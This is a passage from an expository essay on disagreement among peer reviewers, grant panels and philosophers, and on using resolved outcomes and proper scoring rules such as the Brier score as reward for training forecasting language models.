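| **Tired or mismatched reviewers** | Repeat scores from the same reviewers, and scores from specialists with more time | Reviewers contradict themselves, and specialists with more time agree better |
| **A crowded borderline** | Scores or rankings as well as decisions | Splits occur almost entirely near the cut-off |
| **Different weights** | Separate scores for novelty, rigour and usefulness | Committees agree on each quality but not on the overall score |

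Borderline papers explain only some of the disagreement in the 2021 data. If a narrow acceptance and a narrow rejection count as agreement, disagreement falls from 23.0% to 16.0%. But on 24 papers the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous, which is hard to explain by indecision.

The best evidence on whether tiredness and poor matching cause reviewers to disagree comes from grant applications. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) studied 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Subject specialists disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, although the researchers had expected them to agree more. Reviewers with a more in-depth role disagreed about 6% less. Specialists may have received harder applications or noticed more to argue about, but these results make it unlikely that poor matching was the main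 cause of disagreement. Removing differences in leniency would have reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%.

In *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* (Schmaling and Gallo, 2024), experienced reviewers scored summaries of invented proposals, and 83 of them scored the same summaries again two weeks later. The intraclass correlation for each summary gives the share of the differences between its reviewers that recurred. For the overall score, it was 0.61 for a strong proposal and 0.00, 0.53 and 0.62 for three versions with weaknesses. The differences therefore mixed noise with stable opinion, but only 26 to 30 people rescored each weaker version, too few to measure the proportions well.

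Cortes and Lawrence describe half of the variation in conference scores as subjective, after adjusting for reviewers' leniency. Their model divides each score into a part that reviewers share, the reviewer's leniency, and the reviewer's own opinion of the paper. But each reviewer scored a paper only once, so the "opinion" part also contains noise, as in a single round of story ratings.

Their estimates also imply that two individual reviewers' scores would correlate at 0.50. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averages of three reviewers' scores should then correlate at 0.75, but the two committees' averages correlated at only 0.55. Reviewers on the same committee may have influenced one another, which would make their standards look more similar than they are. In 2021, discussion and authors' replies barely changed the correlation between the committees' average scores, which was 0.575 beforehand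 and 0.586 afterwards.

Nobody in either experiment collected the separate scores needed to test for different weights. Cortes and Lawrence recommend collecting them and having the organisers decide how to combine them. If the weights are the problem, this would make decisions more consistent, but it would do so by imposing a shared standard.

### Co-authors who disagree about their own papers

For *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) asked authors at the 2021 conference to rank their own submissions by scientific contribution. When the conference had accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author ranked the rejected one higher 34% of the time. When two co-authors ranked the same pair of joint papers and neither called it a tie, they disagreed 32% of the time.

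Many models of peer review assume that each paper has a true quality. Rastogi and colleagues argue that its authors would be most likely to know it, at least in relative terms. Since authors disagree, it may be "fundamentally hard or impossible to objectively rank papers".

The survey can't show whether judging a paper's quality is hard or impossible. Co-authors may disagree because they each favour the paper on which they did most of the work, because the two papers are nearly equal in quality, or because they have different ideas of what a contribution is. Authors also aren't especially good at predicting how other people will judge their work. Their median estimate of a paper's chance of acceptance was 70%, but the conference accepted about a quarter of papers.

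The 32% rate of disagreement is well below the 50% that coin tosses would produce. If opinions of papers follow a bell curve, it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.54 between co-authors, similar to the correlation between committees. Co-authors seem to share much of their judgement, but it is unclear whether the remaining differences come from taste or error. Asking each author to rank the papers again a month later would at least show how much of the difference is noise.

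### Grant panels and the problem of restricted range

Reviewers of grant applications can look even less consistent. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. An application's result seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed.

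Discussion produced agreement only within each panel. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67 among members of the same panel after discussion, but −0.05 between panels. Someone who watched only one panel might have thought its members were converging on the right answer. The separate panels of retina specialists, by contrast, agreed closely with one another.

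Reviewers may also apply different standards to the same criticisms. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, quotes a member of the team who found that each reviewer was internally consistent, but saw no consistency between reviewers in how they turned a number of weaknesses into a score.

However, these applications were all good. According to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*, every one had won funding, either immediately or after revision. This is *restricted range*, in which the items differ so little that even sensible judges seem unreliable. Suppose differences between applications and between reviewers each contribute a variance of 1. The intraclass correlation is then 1 / (1 + 1), or 0.50. If the researchers keep only the strong applications and the variance between them falls to 0.2, the correlation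 drops to 0.2 / 1.2, or 0.17, although the reviewers haven't changed.

In the Norwegian data, for example, reviewers at the Foundation Dam differed from the average score by only 0.54 points on a seven-point scale, the least of the four funders. Yet their intraclass correlation was also the lowest, at 0.18, because Dam's scores were bunched together. At the Kavli Trust, the average difference was larger, at 1.00 point, but the correlation was higher, at 0.26.

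Schmaling and Gallo describe a reanalysis that addressed the problem. Seven earlier studies had reported correlations between 0.00 and 0.50 for the average of several reviewers, but several of them had included only a narrow range of applications, such as the top 18%. Two datasets with the full range gave correlations of 0.61 and 0.64.

So Pier and colleagues' results are weak evidence that grant quality is purely a matter of opinion. They are more relevant to a funder, whose difficult choices are mostly between good applications. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* supports this reading. It found that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the best. Part of that gap comes from the scale, because scores from 1.0 to 1.9 counted as fundable and scores from 2.0 to 5.0 did not.

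### Recent trials and AI reviewers

No conference seems to have repeated the two-committee experiment since 2021. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, instead used the public reviews of 36,113 papers to estimate how often two committees would have disagreed at ICLR, another machine learning conference. The estimates were 20–25% of papers between 2017 and 2025, with no clear trend. The true figure may be higher, because the method gave 21.9% instead of the observed 26.6% when Huang tested it on the 2021 NeurIPS papers that received decisions, assuming four reviewers per paper.

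In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial at the ICML conference that compared two review policies rather than repeating the same review. One policy banned reviewers from using language models, and the other let them use the models to understand papers and polish their writing. The acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%. Similar rates don't show that both groups would have accepted the same papers, since the two NeurIPS committees also accepted almost equal numbers but chose different ones. The difference between the groups was also smaller than the policies intended, because 22.5% of surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model.

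Human disagreement also affects how developers should judge an AI reviewer. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compares a reward model with human reviewers, who agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time, across 26,731 submissions. This is a sensible reference point, but a model could exceed it. If scores follow a bell curve, 61% agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34 between reviewers. A model that perfectly predicted the opinion of a very large panel would then match a single reviewer about 70% of the time, because it wouldn't have a second reviewer's noise.

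*APRES* (2026) reports that different language models reviewing papers disagreed about acceptance less often than the NeurIPS committees did. But the models may agree because they learned from similar data. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that both accepted the papers with the most references would agree with each other and still choose badly. Checking whether consistent scores are any good therefore requires comparing them with something other than more scores.

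### Comparing scores with later citations

Cortes and Lawrence measured later success by citations counted seven years after the conference. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between average scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05. They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, many of which had appeared at other respected conferences, and found a correlation of 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

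Restricted range explains some of this contrast. The accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and scores that hardly vary can't predict much. If the correlation across all submissions is r, and the standard deviation of scores in a selected group is u times that of all submissions, the correlation within the group should be

r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Suppose r is 0.30, scores follow a bell curve and the conference accepts exactly the top quarter. Then u is 0.49 for accepted papers and 0.73 for rejected ones, which gives correlations of 0.15 and 0.22. Cortes and Lawrence also found 0.22 for rejected papers, but their 0.05 for accepted papers is about two standard errors below 0.15. Reviewers may therefore be worse at telling good papers from excellent ones than at ranking weaker papers, but the evidence for this is weaker than the gap between 0.05 and 0.22 suggests.

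Even a high correlation between review scores and citations would not show that reviewers had detected an independent fact about quality. A citation is another researcher's response to a paper, so a citation count is more like the verdict of a second, much larger panel than a measurement. Researchers cite work they have heard of, and acceptance at a famous conference makes a paper better known. A correct and useful result in a small field may receive few citations, and companies can adopt a method without citing the paper that introduced it.

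Citations may partly reflect how clearly a paper is written. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews predicted citations better (0.25) than their answers about whether a paper could have a major impact (0.16). Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers felt more confident about clearly written papers, and that other researchers also found those papers easier to cite. Citations can settle whether a paper would become well known, but anyone judging whether it is good still has to decide how much being well known matters.

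### Comparing grant scores with later output

Grant scores seem to predict later output somewhat better. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes an analysis of about 130,000 NIH grants. When a grant's score was one standard deviation worse, the research tended to receive 15% fewer citations and to lead to 14% fewer patents and 19% fewer high-impact papers. These figures control for the applicants' earlier publications, so the reviewers apparently did more than reward a strong record.

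A reanalysis found that this predictive power was limited to the top 2% of scores. For grants in the top 20%, the scores had an AUC of 0.54, meaning that the more successful of two grants had received the better score only 54% of the time, hardly more than chance. The success of the top 2% may also be partly due to the *Matthew effect*, in which researchers receive more credit because they are already well known.

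Restricted range makes a weak result likely here, even if reviewers can rank the full set of applications well. But the NIH's cut-off usually falls between the top 10% and the top 20%, so scores in this range decide who gets funded. A designer who trains a model to compare good answers faces the same problem.

Funders also rarely learn what would have happened to the applications they rejected. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* covers a programme with 2,063 applications, but researchers could follow only the 227 that won funding. A rejected experiment may never take place, whereas a rejected conference paper can still appear elsewhere. If a funder chose by lottery among all the applications it considered sound, some with middling scores would go ahead, and researchers could compare their results with those of the highest-scoring applications.

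## Whether disagreement that survives full information shows there is no fact

Suppose two reviewers check every proof in a conference paper, read all the earlier work and take as long as they like, but one still thinks the paper is excellent and the other thinks it is dull. Their disagreement might mean that there is no right answer. Moral philosophers have argued for decades about a similar inference from disagreement about right and wrong, and much of what they say applies to any subject on which well-informed people keep disagreeing.

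### The argument from disagreement

The best-known version comes from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who argued in 1977 that there are no moral facts. It goes roughly as follows:

1. People disagree about moral questions, both between societies and within them, and their disagreement persists.
2. If there were moral facts that people could detect, we would expect opinions to converge on them.
3. The best explanation of the disagreement is therefore that moral opinions reflect people's ways of life, not moral facts.
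4. So there are no moral facts.

Mackie thought that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. By contrast, he attributed disagreement among scientists to speculation and inadequate evidence.

The step from 3 to 4 is weak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) points out that people could approve of monogamy because they grew up with it, whether or not there are moral facts. Mackie's explanation shows at most that we don't need moral facts to explain people's opinions. That removes one reason for believing in such facts, but it isn't a reason to think there are none.

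Premise 2 is also doubtful unless we limit it to facts that people are able to discover. The philosopher David Wiggins put the general idea this way: "If X is true, then X will under favourable circumstances command convergence". But Julius Caesar had some exact number of hairs on the day he died, and historians will never agree on what it was.

### No fact, or a fact out of reach

Someone can therefore conclude from disagreement either that there is no fact (the metaphysical conclusion) or that there may be a fact but people can't reliably find out what it is (the epistemic conclusion). *Realists*, who believe in objective moral facts, can accept the epistemic conclusion without giving up their view. But Enoch (2009), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, considers this a last resort even for a realist, because moral facts that nobody can know are little comfort.

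Concluding that neither side knows the answer takes less support than concluding that there is no fact. The Stanford entry describes the philosopher Sarah McGrath's principle that a belief isn't knowledge if another person denies it and you have no more reason to think they are wrong than that you are. McGrath applies this to disputed issues such as capital punishment and eating meat. The principle doesn't count against the belief that pain is bad, which nearly everyone shares. It also leaves open whether either side could come to know the answer later.

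If there is a fact that people can't yet establish, adopting a standard would end the dispute without making the chosen answer more likely to be true, so it would be better to look for new evidence.

### Why ordinary disagreement is weak evidence

Many ancient Greeks thought slavery permissible, and most people now think it wrong. The Greeks may have been mistaken, so this disagreement doesn't show that there is no fact about whether slavery is wrong. Philosophers call an account that traces a disagreement to error or bias a *defusing explanation*, since it leaves room for a fact.

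Such explanations are often easy to find. Two societies may treat corpses differently because they disagree about what happens after death. People who disagree about the death penalty may disagree about its effects. Self-interest can also distort people's judgement. Enoch's example is Peter Singer and Peter Unger's argument that we should give almost all our money to famine relief. Even if they are right, most people have a strong motive not to see it. Enoch adds that it would have been surprising if the American South had condemned slavery while the North defended it.

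But Enoch doubts that factual errors explain every moral disagreement. Teaching a Nazi about the physiology of pain would probably not make them support human rights. The stronger version of the argument therefore concerns disagreement among people who know all the relevant facts, reason well and are impartial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a disagreement *radical* if it would persist even in the best conditions human inquirers could hope for.

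The updating rule for retinal graders shows why the conditions matter. Suppose lasting disagreement has a 90% chance of occurring if a question has no answer. Among ordinary people, who are often ignorant or biased, it might have an 80% chance even if there is an answer. Someone who starts at even odds and observes lasting disagreement among them should put the chance of "no answer" at only 53%. If ideal judges had a 10% chance of lasting disagreement about a question with an answer, observing it among them would raise the figure to 90%. However, 10% would be far too low for a very hard question.

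Nobody has observed ideal judges, so philosophers look for disagreements that seem likely to survive ideal conditions. John Doris and Alexandra Plakias propose an example from research by the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett. Certain kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than in the North. Cohen and Nisbett attribute this to a "culture of honor" that permits harsh responses even to minor insults. Many early settlers in the South were descended from herders, for whom a reputation for violent retaliation helped deter cattle thieves. Doris and Plakias argue that ignorance of non-moral facts doesn't plausibly explain the difference in attitudes. Richard Brandt reached a similar conclusion in 1954 about moral differences between the Hopi people and white Americans.

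Doris and Plakias rightly present their conclusion as tentative, because Cohen and Nisbett's findings don't show what southerners or northerners would think after long reflection. The two groups may also have different factual beliefs about what happens to a man who lets an insult pass.

### Whether moral argument brings people together

If lasting disagreement counts against moral facts, growing agreement might count in their favour. Michael Smith argued in 1994 that moral argument tends to produce agreement. According to Hassan's *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, Smith reasoned that people once disagreed about slavery as stubbornly as they now disagree about other issues, and that moral argument helped to resolve the dispute. He inferred that fully rational people would converge, and that the best explanation for this is that there are moral truths. Michael Huemer makes a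 similar case from the spread of democracy and women's suffrage and the decline of torture.

Hassan accepts for the sake of argument that opinions have converged, but questions why. An eloquent speaker can win people over with a bad argument. People also go along with a group. In a 1936 experiment by M. A. Sherif, people in a dark room watched a spot of light that seemed to move. Their judgements of the movement differed widely at first, but converged when they had to describe it to the group. Rulers can apply pressure too, as when Islamic states taxed non-Muslims and so gave them a reason to convert. And people in many countries now wear the same brands of trainers, but nobody would explain this by saying they had discovered which shoes are best.

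Huemer thinks it would be a large coincidence if unrelated pressures had pushed so many countries in the same direction. Hassan replies that a single cause could have done so. Equality, for example, may appeal to people in many societies because it protects the weaker majority from a powerful few. Hassan thinks the mere possibility of such an explanation defeats Smith's argument, but as Enoch notes about inferences of this kind, a rival explanation has to be better, not just possible. Still, Smith needs historical evidence that good arguments changed people's minds, and convergence alone doesn't provide it.

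Convergence therefore does not prove that there is a fact. Bernard Williams made this point by comparing ethics with science. When scientists converge, the best explanation may be that their answer describes how things are. Williams thought that people might also come to agree about ethics, but that their agreement would have a different explanation. In the case of the trainers, advertising and global trade explain the agreement without any fact about which shoes are best.

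### Lasting disagreement among philosophers

In the National Humanities Center's *Moral Skepticism and Moral Disagreement*, Brian Leiter develops an idea from Nietzsche about disagreement among moral philosophers. They ought to be the closest people to ideal judges, because they spend their careers on moral questions and often have no obvious material stake in the answers. Utilitarians judge actions by their effects on well-being, while Kantians judge them by whether they respect certain principles. The two sides have refined their theories for more than two hundred years without agreeing on a foundation, and lifelong Kantians hardly ever become utilitarians. Leiter thinks the best explanation is that there are no moral facts, and that philosophers find reasons for whatever theory meets their psychological needs.

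In a reply that the National Humanities Center published with the essay, Ralph Wedgwood objects that the disagreement is too narrow to support this conclusion. Moral philosophers agree that it is normally wrong to lie, break promises or torture people, and disagree mostly about what ultimately makes these things wrong. They may also be less convinced than they sound. A philosopher who gives one theory a 40% chance of being true and two rivals 30% each may reasonably defend the first while thinking it more likely false than true. Universities encourage such disagreement by rewarding original answers to the hardest questions.

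The appeal to psychological needs is not decisive either. Another commentator on the essay points out that an investment banker has a strong motive to believe that loose regulation is harmless. Whether loose regulation contributed to a financial crisis is still a question of fact.

These replies count against the claim that there are no moral facts at all, but they leave open whether there is a fact about which foundational theory is correct. Derek Parfit suggested that it is too early to tell, because philosophers have studied ethics independently of religion for only a short time.

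### Companions in guilt and self-defeat

Many philosophers answer Leiter by pointing to *companions in guilt*, other subjects where experts disagree but few people would say there are no facts. Historians, for example, have argued for at least 50 years about whether rulers imposed the English Reformation or a popular movement drove it, and physicists disagree about string theory.

These examples show that experts can disagree about a fact for a long time. But physicists often agree on what evidence would settle a dispute, even if they can't obtain it, whereas Kantians and utilitarians may not agree on what would settle theirs. Enoch accepts that there is no agreed method for resolving moral disputes, but argues that this is just more disagreement, now about method, so it can't by itself show that disagreement counts against a fact.

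Jonas (2019), in *Mathematical and moral disagreement*, argues that moral disagreement is only partly analogous to mathematicians' disagreement about which axioms of set theory are true. On a *pluralist* view of mathematics, rival axioms can be true of different mathematical structures, so both sides may be describing something real. Moral disagreements are harder to reconcile with moral facts in this way.

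Leiter's argument is hardest to defend when it is applied to philosophy itself. Philosophers also have lasting disagreements about knowledge and the nature of time, so Leiter's reasoning suggests that there may be no facts about those subjects either. Leiter is willing to accept much of this. But the claim that a lack of facts best explains lasting disagreement is itself disputed among philosophers. Sampson concludes in *The Self-Undermining Arguments from Disagreement* that, by Leiter's own standards, there is no fact about whether this claim is true, so nobody should accept Leiter's argument on the basis of it.

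Leiter replies that philosophers have only recently begun to debate what their disagreement shows, and that many resist the sceptical answer because their livelihoods depend on doing so. Wedgwood answers that philosophers have argued since Plato about whether any subject lacks objective facts.

Self-defeat is a serious problem for a general rule that lasting expert disagreement means there is no fact. It is much less of a problem for someone who treats disagreement as one piece of evidence about a particular question, such as which of two short stories is better. A self-defeating argument may also still have a true conclusion.

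### Several arguments that sound alike

Enoch suspects that people find the argument from disagreement persuasive partly because they confuse several arguments with one another. Each needs an extra premise to show that there is no fact.

| Starting point | Extra premise needed | Enoch's objection |
|---|---|---|
| **It is arrogant to call another culture mistaken** | If a claim is arrogant, it is false | Arrogance may be a reason not to say something, but not a reason to disbelieve it |
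| **Two societies disagree** | Neither society is mistaken | Only someone who already rejects moral facts would accept this |
| **Moral disagreement is widespread** | Error and bias don't explain it as well as a lack of facts does | Self-interest alone explains a great deal of it |
| **No method is sure to settle moral disputes** | Any moral truth must be one that a method could get everyone to accept | People can resist a truth because they are biased or reason badly |
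| **Moral opinions have not converged** | Convergence is the only good reason to believe in facts | There may be other reasons |
| **Rational people could disagree for ever** | Neither of them has made a mistake | We can't assume this without first deciding whether there is a fact |

Arithmetic illustrates the objection about rational people. Joan and John, both clever and careful, do the same long calculation and get different results, although neither is tired or short of information. We conclude that at least one of them slipped, because we already believe the calculation has one right answer. A moral realist can say the same about two thoughtful people who disagree about whether to criminalise a drug.

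The updating rule gives a similar result. Someone who sees a 1% chance that a calculation has no right answer should raise it to only 8% after seeing evidence that is nine times as likely if there is no right answer as if there is one. But Enoch concedes that a disagreement in which nobody seems to be at fault carries some weight for people with no view either way. A designer who doesn't yet know how to classify a task is usually in that position.

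### Listing what each side would have to be getting wrong

Under Crispin Wright's test, a subject has *cognitive command* if we can know in advance that any disagreement about it must come from someone lacking information, judging in circumstances that invite error, or reasoning badly. Arithmetic has cognitive command, because if Joan and John get different results, at least one of them must have misread a number, lost concentration or made a faulty step. Taste in painting doesn't seem to have it. In Kölbel's example, Olivia and Felicity can disagree about Matisse and Picasso without either making a mistake.

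It is hard to say what the two women disagree about. If each is only reporting a preference, both reports are true and there is no disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to avoid this result. The women may be judging the same claim, whose truth depends on the standards of whoever assesses it. Or their attitudes may conflict, as they would if the women had to choose one painting for a shared wall.

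People can also be at fault when there is no fact of the matter. Enoch points out that if the question of whether abortion is permissible has no definite answer, activists on both sides are wrong to insist that it has one.

To apply Wright's idea, a designer can ask each side to list the errors the other would have to be making. A third person should be able to check each error without taking a side. "Has bad taste" and "has the wrong values" don't qualify, because they only restate the disagreement. Looking for contradictions isn't enough, since a wildly false theory of physics can be consistent. The designer then corrects the errors that turn out to be real and asks both sides again.

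| Dispute | Errors a third person could check | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| **Is this spot on a retinal photograph a microaneurysm?** | Not knowing that the spot appears on other patients' photographs; using a dim screen; confusing dust with lesions | Nothing, unless the photograph is too poor to tell |
| **Should the state criminalise this drug?** | Being wrong about its health effects; having heard only one side; profiting from its sale | How much personal freedom matters compared with health |
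| **Do forests have value apart from their benefit to people and animals?** | Being wrong about which species depend on them; contradicting oneself about similar cases | Whether anything matters if no creature can feel it |
| **Is Matisse better than Picasso?** | Forgetting the paintings; having seen only bad reproductions | Which painter each person prefers |

Sampson takes the dispute about forests from the philosopher Justin Horn, who thinks it could continue even if both sides had full information and reasoned flawlessly. The drug dispute is partly factual, and the list separates those parts from the question of how to weigh freedom against health.

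If correcting one of the listed errors ends the dispute, at least part of the task probably concerned a fact. If the disagreement remains after all the listed errors have been ruled out or corrected, that is evidence that the answer depends on a standard, but not proof, since both sides may lack the same information. People in that position can often say what information would help settle the dispute, as the forecasters who disagreed about the risk from AI could, but someone who values forests for their own sake may be unable to name any.

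### Good critics and what ordinary people claim

Even if there are no independent facts about taste, some judgements may be better than others. In the eighteenth century, David Hume wrote that ranking the poet John Ogilby equal to Milton was as absurd as calling a molehill as high as the mountain on Tenerife. Hume's standard was the joint verdict of ideal critics, who have good sense, fine perception, long practice, wide experience of other works and no prejudice. A reader who dismisses Milton after skimming a page can be wrong by this standard.

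On one reading of Hume, ideal critics' approval makes a work good. Goodness is then a shared standard, not an independent fact, even if every ideal critic agrees. Agreement alone can't show whether this reading is right, as in the *Euthyphro*. Hume also accepted that good critics could blamelessly differ because of temperament or the customs of their time, so there may be no single standard on those points.

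Hume and Kant both thought that ordinary people treat some judgements of beauty as more than private preferences. According to Kant, someone who calls a thing beautiful demands that others agree. In *De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum?* (2019), Cova, Olivola and colleagues tested this with 2,392 people in 19 countries. Participants described something they found very beautiful, then imagined meeting someone who did not find it beautiful at all.

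| Answer | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| **One of us is correct and the other is not** | 7% |
| **Both of us are correct** | 41% |
| **Neither is correct, and it makes no sense to talk about correctness** | 52% |

The share who thought only one person was correct ranged from 4.8% in Europe to 22.0% in South and Southeast Asia, and it was the least popular answer in every region. By contrast, in an earlier survey of philosophers, 41% of respondents called aesthetic value objective.

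The wording may have lowered the 7% figure, because saying that you don't *find* something beautiful sounds like a report of your own reaction, which can hardly be wrong. In an earlier study, the other person claimed that the object *was* not beautiful, and still only 10% of participants thought that just one side was right. But that study had only 20 participants, all French. Neither study asked people to compare a great work with a poor one, as Hume did with Milton and Ogilby, and people may be more willing to say that only one side is right in such extreme cases.

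Cova and colleagues also found that more educated people were no more likely to think that only one side can be correct. The share who thought so was 10.1% among people whose education ended at high school and 3.6% among those with a master's or similar degree. But general education is a poor substitute for the long practice Hume had in mind, so trained critics might answer differently.

These answers fit the finding that taste in art is largely private. They don't show whether a standard of beauty exists, since most people could be wrong about that. But they suggest that most people would not already regard critics' verdicts as binding on them if a designer adopted those verdicts as the correct answers for everyone.

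## Waiting for outcomes and using them as reward

Events will settle some disagreements without the need for critics. If a friend says that an employer is financially sound and the firm goes bankrupt soon afterwards, the friend was wrong, however many people agreed. A designer can base reward on such outcomes, so that it doesn't depend on anyone's approval. But many questions never resolve, and an event may settle a different question from the one the designer asked.

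### When an outcome settles a question

A designer can check five things before relying on an outcome.

| Check | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| **It will occur** | Will the firm publish its accounts by 30 June? | Was the mole that a surgeon removed and threw away cancerous? |
| **It comes soon enough to use** | Will it rain in Dallas tomorrow? | Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? |
| **People will agree on how to read it** | Which team won the match? | Is the peace permanent? |
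| **It measures what was asked** | Test scores, for which of two methods scores higher on that test | Citations, for which of two papers is better |
| **It can be traced to the answer** | Did the model's program crash? | Did the patient recover because of the model's advice? |

A question can fail the first check and still have a fact of the matter. A mole that no laboratory examined was still either cancerous or not. The designer can't reward answers about that mole, but can measure raters' accuracy on moles that a laboratory did examine and give the accurate raters more weight on the unexamined ones. This works less well if surgeons send only suspicious moles to the laboratory, since raters who are accurate on those may be less accurate on the others.

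An outcome also doesn't turn a matter of taste into a fact. Sales figures for two short stories, like citation counts for two papers, only show how a larger group responded.

### Disputed resolutions

Prediction markets show how hard it is to write a question that an event will settle. Traders buy contracts that pay out if something happens, so someone has to decide whether it did. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a dispute from June 2026. The United States and Iran had announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, but the contract required a "permanent" end to hostilities. Traders who agreed about everything the two governments had announced could still disagree about whether it met that requirement.

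A new attack would show that the peace was not permanent, but no number of years without one could show that it was. "No strikes by either country within 90 days of signing" would have had an answer on a known date, though it is narrower than the question the traders were betting on.

The decision fell to anonymous holders of a crypto token, nine of whom controlled half the voting power. When a vote settles a contract, the result depends on how the voters read the wording. A model rewarded on such contracts would learn partly to predict the voters. In July, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reported a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process for settling outcomes is open to manipulation. A designer can reduce this risk by specifying, before the event, which source will settle the outcome and how it will be read.

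### Scoring a probability

Forecasters usually can't be sure what will happen, so it makes sense to ask them for a probability. The *Brier score* measures how far the probability was from the outcome:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The table shows the scores for events that each have a true chance of 70%.

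| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't | Average over many events |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **60%** | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| **70%** | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| **100%** | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The honest forecast of 70% has the best average, which makes the Brier score a *proper* scoring rule. Some reasonable-looking scores are not proper. If forecasters lost points equal to the distance between p and y, a forecast of 70% would lose 0.42 on average and a forecast of 100% only 0.30, so training on that score would teach a model to exaggerate.

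If q is the true chance, the average Brier score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The q(1 − q) part comes from chance, and no forecaster can remove it. It is 0.21 for events with a 70% chance and about 0.05 for events with a 95% chance. A forecaster can therefore get a better score just by answering easier questions, so scores are comparable only when they come from the same questions.

Chance also makes it slow to tell good forecasters from slightly worse ones. If the true chance of an event is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% scores 0.07 better than one who says 60% when the event happens, and 0.13 worse when it doesn't. The average gain is 0.01 per question, with a standard deviation of 0.092. The standard error of the average over n questions is 0.092 / √n, so it takes about 340 questions for the gain to equal two standard errors.

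On 100 questions, the worse forecaster scores better whenever fewer than 65 of the events happen, which is about 12% of the time. Even with 340 questions, the measured gap would reach two standard errors only about half the time, and it would take about 680 questions to reach that level four times out of five. These figures assume that the questions are independent, but twenty questions about one election may all go the same way.

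A single outcome therefore settles whether the event happened, but not whether 70% was the right forecast for it.

### Training a model on resolved events

Developers can use these scores as reward for a language model, in five steps:

1. A program or language model writes a question about a future event, using dated sources.
2. The developer sets a cut-off date and hides everything published after it.
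3. The model reasons about the question and gives a probability, usually several times.
4. Once the event is over, someone or something with access to later sources decides what happened.
5. Training scores each forecast and makes the reasoning behind the better ones more likely.

The developer doesn't have to wait for an outcome if the event has already happened when training starts and the model can't know the result. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way on questions from Polymarket. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) uses questions generated from news articles instead. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about events that haven't happened yet. Its system poses questions at 8 pm, stores the forecasts, looks for the answers at 8:30 pm the next day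 and then gives the reward.

| | Turtel and colleagues (2025) | *Future-as-Label* | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | 14 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters | Three models of 3 to 8 billion |
| **Training questions** | 10,000 from Polymarket and 100,000 generated | 5,120 generated | 500 a day for eight days |
| **Information** | Earlier news headlines | Earlier news articles | The model's own web searches |
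| **Reward** | Brier score, reversed | Logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome | Brier score, reversed |

The logarithmic reward is also proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. A forecast of 99% for something that doesn't happen gets a penalty of 4.6, compared with 0.7 for a forecast of 50%.

Training improved the forecasts in all three projects. On 1,265 test questions, the 2025 model's Brier score fell from 0.215 to 0.190, which is better than the 0.202 that OpenAI's much larger o1 scored. Polymarket's prices scored 0.151, so the model closed about two-fifths of its gap to the market. Part of this gain came from combining seven forecasts per question.

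The *Future-as-Label* model improved from 0.247 to 0.179 on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, while a model seven times its size scored 0.211. But the original model did hardly better than answering 50% every time, and it was poorly *calibrated*, meaning that its probabilities didn't match how often events happened. Training reduced the average mismatch from 22 to 10 percentage points. If the mismatch was about equal at every level of confidence, better calibration explains roughly half of the improvement (0.22² − 0.10² ≈ 0.038, out of 0.068). The model probably learned a good deal about how confident to be as well as about what would happen.

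Han and colleagues' three models became more accurate and better calibrated over the eight days. The researchers tested every version on the same 500 questions on a single day, so the results depend partly on that day's news.

### How a proper score can still teach overconfidence

The way training uses a score can undo the score's advantages. A common method has the model make several forecasts of the same event, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening and the model makes two forecasts, 90% and 100%. The 100% forecast scores better by 0.01 if the event happens and worse by 0.19 if it doesn't, so the 90% forecast is better on average. But dividing by the standard deviation makes these two differences the same size, so training favors the 100% forecast, which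 scores better 90% of the time.

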